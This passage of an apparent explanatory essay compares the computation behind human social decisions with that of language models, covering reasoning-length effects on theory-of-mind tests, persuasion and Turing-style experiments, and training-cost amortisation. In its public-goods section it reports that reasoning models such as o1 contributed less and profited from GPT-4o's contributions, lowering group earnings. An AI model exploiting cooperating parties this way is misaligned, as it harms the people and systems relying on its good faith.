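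The pattern was less regular for models that could switch reasoning on or off. On the hardest test, reasoning lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 56% to 48%, but raised the score of the larger Qwen3-32B from 59% to 68%. Stopping the smaller model's reasoning after 1,500 tokens raised its score to 71%. Those 1,500 tokens take about 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP, a fortieth of the losing Carl's budget.

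Part of the decline may come from a limit on response length. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens where they could. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so some of those responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Question difficulty may also contribute, because hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, but it can't explain the results in which the researchers changed the amount of reasoning themselves.

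Other research also finds only small or unreliable gains. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) describes several studies in which reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on social tests, or did worse. In one study, reasoning added 2 to 11 percentage points on questions that contain a false assumption. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that neither larger models nor the usual reasoning methods reliably improve how models behave in strategic social situations. (Akata and colleagues did find that larger models generally scored better in their games.)

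Extra computation can help when a program uses it differently. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) improved a model's answers about beliefs by spending more computation on each answer, without changing the model's parameters. The prediction step also made GPT-4 better at taking turns. These results are evidence against a general rule that thinking doesn't help in social life. They fit the earlier argument that imagining the first outcome helps much more than imagining the hundredth.

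The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a model that reasons for millions of tokens would choose guests better than one that reasons for thousands. However, developers have trained reasoning models mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody can easily check whether inviting Bob was right, so the models may have had little training in reasoning well about such questions. Better training could make long reasoning more useful, which would make Hastings's prediction look stronger.

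### When the thinker wins and everybody loses

Reasoning can also change a model's goals. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which four players can each put points into a shared pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally. If one player puts in 100 points, the group gets 200, but that player gets only 50 back. The group earns the most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own points.

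GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the researchers had it work through 15 steps first. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which took 26 seconds to respond instead of 2, contributed in 20%. The size of the effect varied by developer. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99% to 93% when it used extended reasoning.

In a single round, keeping the points earns a player the most, so those results don't show worse decisions. The researchers therefore formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 and had them play ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. Hastings would predict this, because the player that thinks longer earns more than the others. But GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Groups of only GPT-4o earned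 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

The longer calculation helps Carl if he only wants to finish ahead of the three people he is with, but if he wants a good time, he would do better in a group of people who don't calculate. The players in this game also could not leave, whereas teenagers can stop inviting someone who never contributes.

### Familiar tests and short acquaintances

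A model may do well on a social test because it has seen the answers. Psychologists have published many versions of the standard questions about false beliefs, and the training text probably includes them. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* notes that models can pass tests designed for people but often fail when a detail of the story changes. High scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that a model would understand Bob.

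This objection applies much less to live conversations, because nobody had written them in advance. The models in the persuasion experiments had certainly been trained on text about British politics. But the debaters had also read about it and prepared for hours, and using what one has read is part of the skill.

A harder objection to answer is that a few minutes with a stranger are very different from four years among people who remember. The persuasion experiments themselves support this objection. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about their views again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The researchers also caution that the models may not outperform a persuader whom the person already knows and trusts.

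Shared background seems to matter even in five-minute games. Llama passed for human in 65% of games with online workers but only 45% with the students, who could ask about things like local lunch spots. Jones and Bergen suggest that this shared background may have helped the students, and that longer tests might be harder for the models.

Keeping track of a long acquaintance also takes computation. A six-hour telephone call at 150 words a minute contains 54,000 words, or about 72,000 tokens. Mistral Large 4 would need about 7 × 10^15 FLOP to read the transcript, seven times the losing Carl's budget of 10^15 FLOP for the whole decision. Reading its maximum of a million tokens would take at least 10^17 FLOP. If good decisions about Bob require rereading everything anybody has said about him, the 10^15 limit is too low for a model of this size.

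A program could avoid most of that work by reading each conversation once and keeping notes. Five pages of notes on Bob take about 3,000 tokens, which leaves 7,000 for the decision. Nobody has tested how well such notes preserve details that become important only later, such as an old quarrel between two people who are now both on the guest list. Alternatively, a model with 7 billion parameters could read the whole transcript for about 10^15 FLOP, though its comprehension would probably be worse.

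Success at persuasion also doesn't demonstrate general competence. The persuaders knew their goal and topic, and the researchers told the models which strategy to use. Carl has to decide for himself what he wants from the party and notice that Bob's feelings are a problem. No experiment has put a language model in a school and compared its popularity with its classmates'.

### The cost of training, spread over the answers

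All these figures leave out training. Hastings found it odd that planning a party should take as much computation as learning the statistics of human language, and the numbers show that the comparison is also far from equal. As with the chess networks, training takes about three times as much computation per token as use, or 6 FLOP per active parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens in 2020:

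6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 30 times the original figure for Carl's afternoon, and later models took much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 4 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. If a developer trained Llama 3.1 just to decide about Bob, that one decision would take 4,000 times as much compute as Hastings allowed.

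But developers train a model once and use it many times, so the training compute is spread over all its answers, as with Carl's learned rule. Llama 3.1 uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer.

| Number of answers | Training compute per answer | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 1 million | 4 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 1 billion | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^16 |
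| 100 billion | 4 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| 1 trillion | 4 × 10^13 | 8.4 × 10^14 |

With a million answers, the total is slightly above the corrected count for Carl's afternoon. With 100 billion, it is close to the losing Carl's limit, and training accounts for a third of it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. If 500 million people each ask ten questions a week, a chatbot gives 100 billion answers in 20 weeks. A training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 12 times as many answers to bring the training share down to the same level.

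Carl had to learn too, so a fair comparison includes his training. Over 16 years, at the corrected rate, his brain processed about 1.5 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 synaptic events, which is 40 to 260 times less than Llama's training. If he makes ten social decisions a day for the next 60 years, his learning comes to between 7 × 10^17 and 4 × 10^18 events per decision, not counting the events during the decision itself. Both totals include learning for other tasks, such as walking and recognising faces for Carl and writing code for Llama. Llama's training per answer still falls much further than Carl's learning per decision, because any number of computers can run copies of the same trained model, while Carl can make only one decision at a time.
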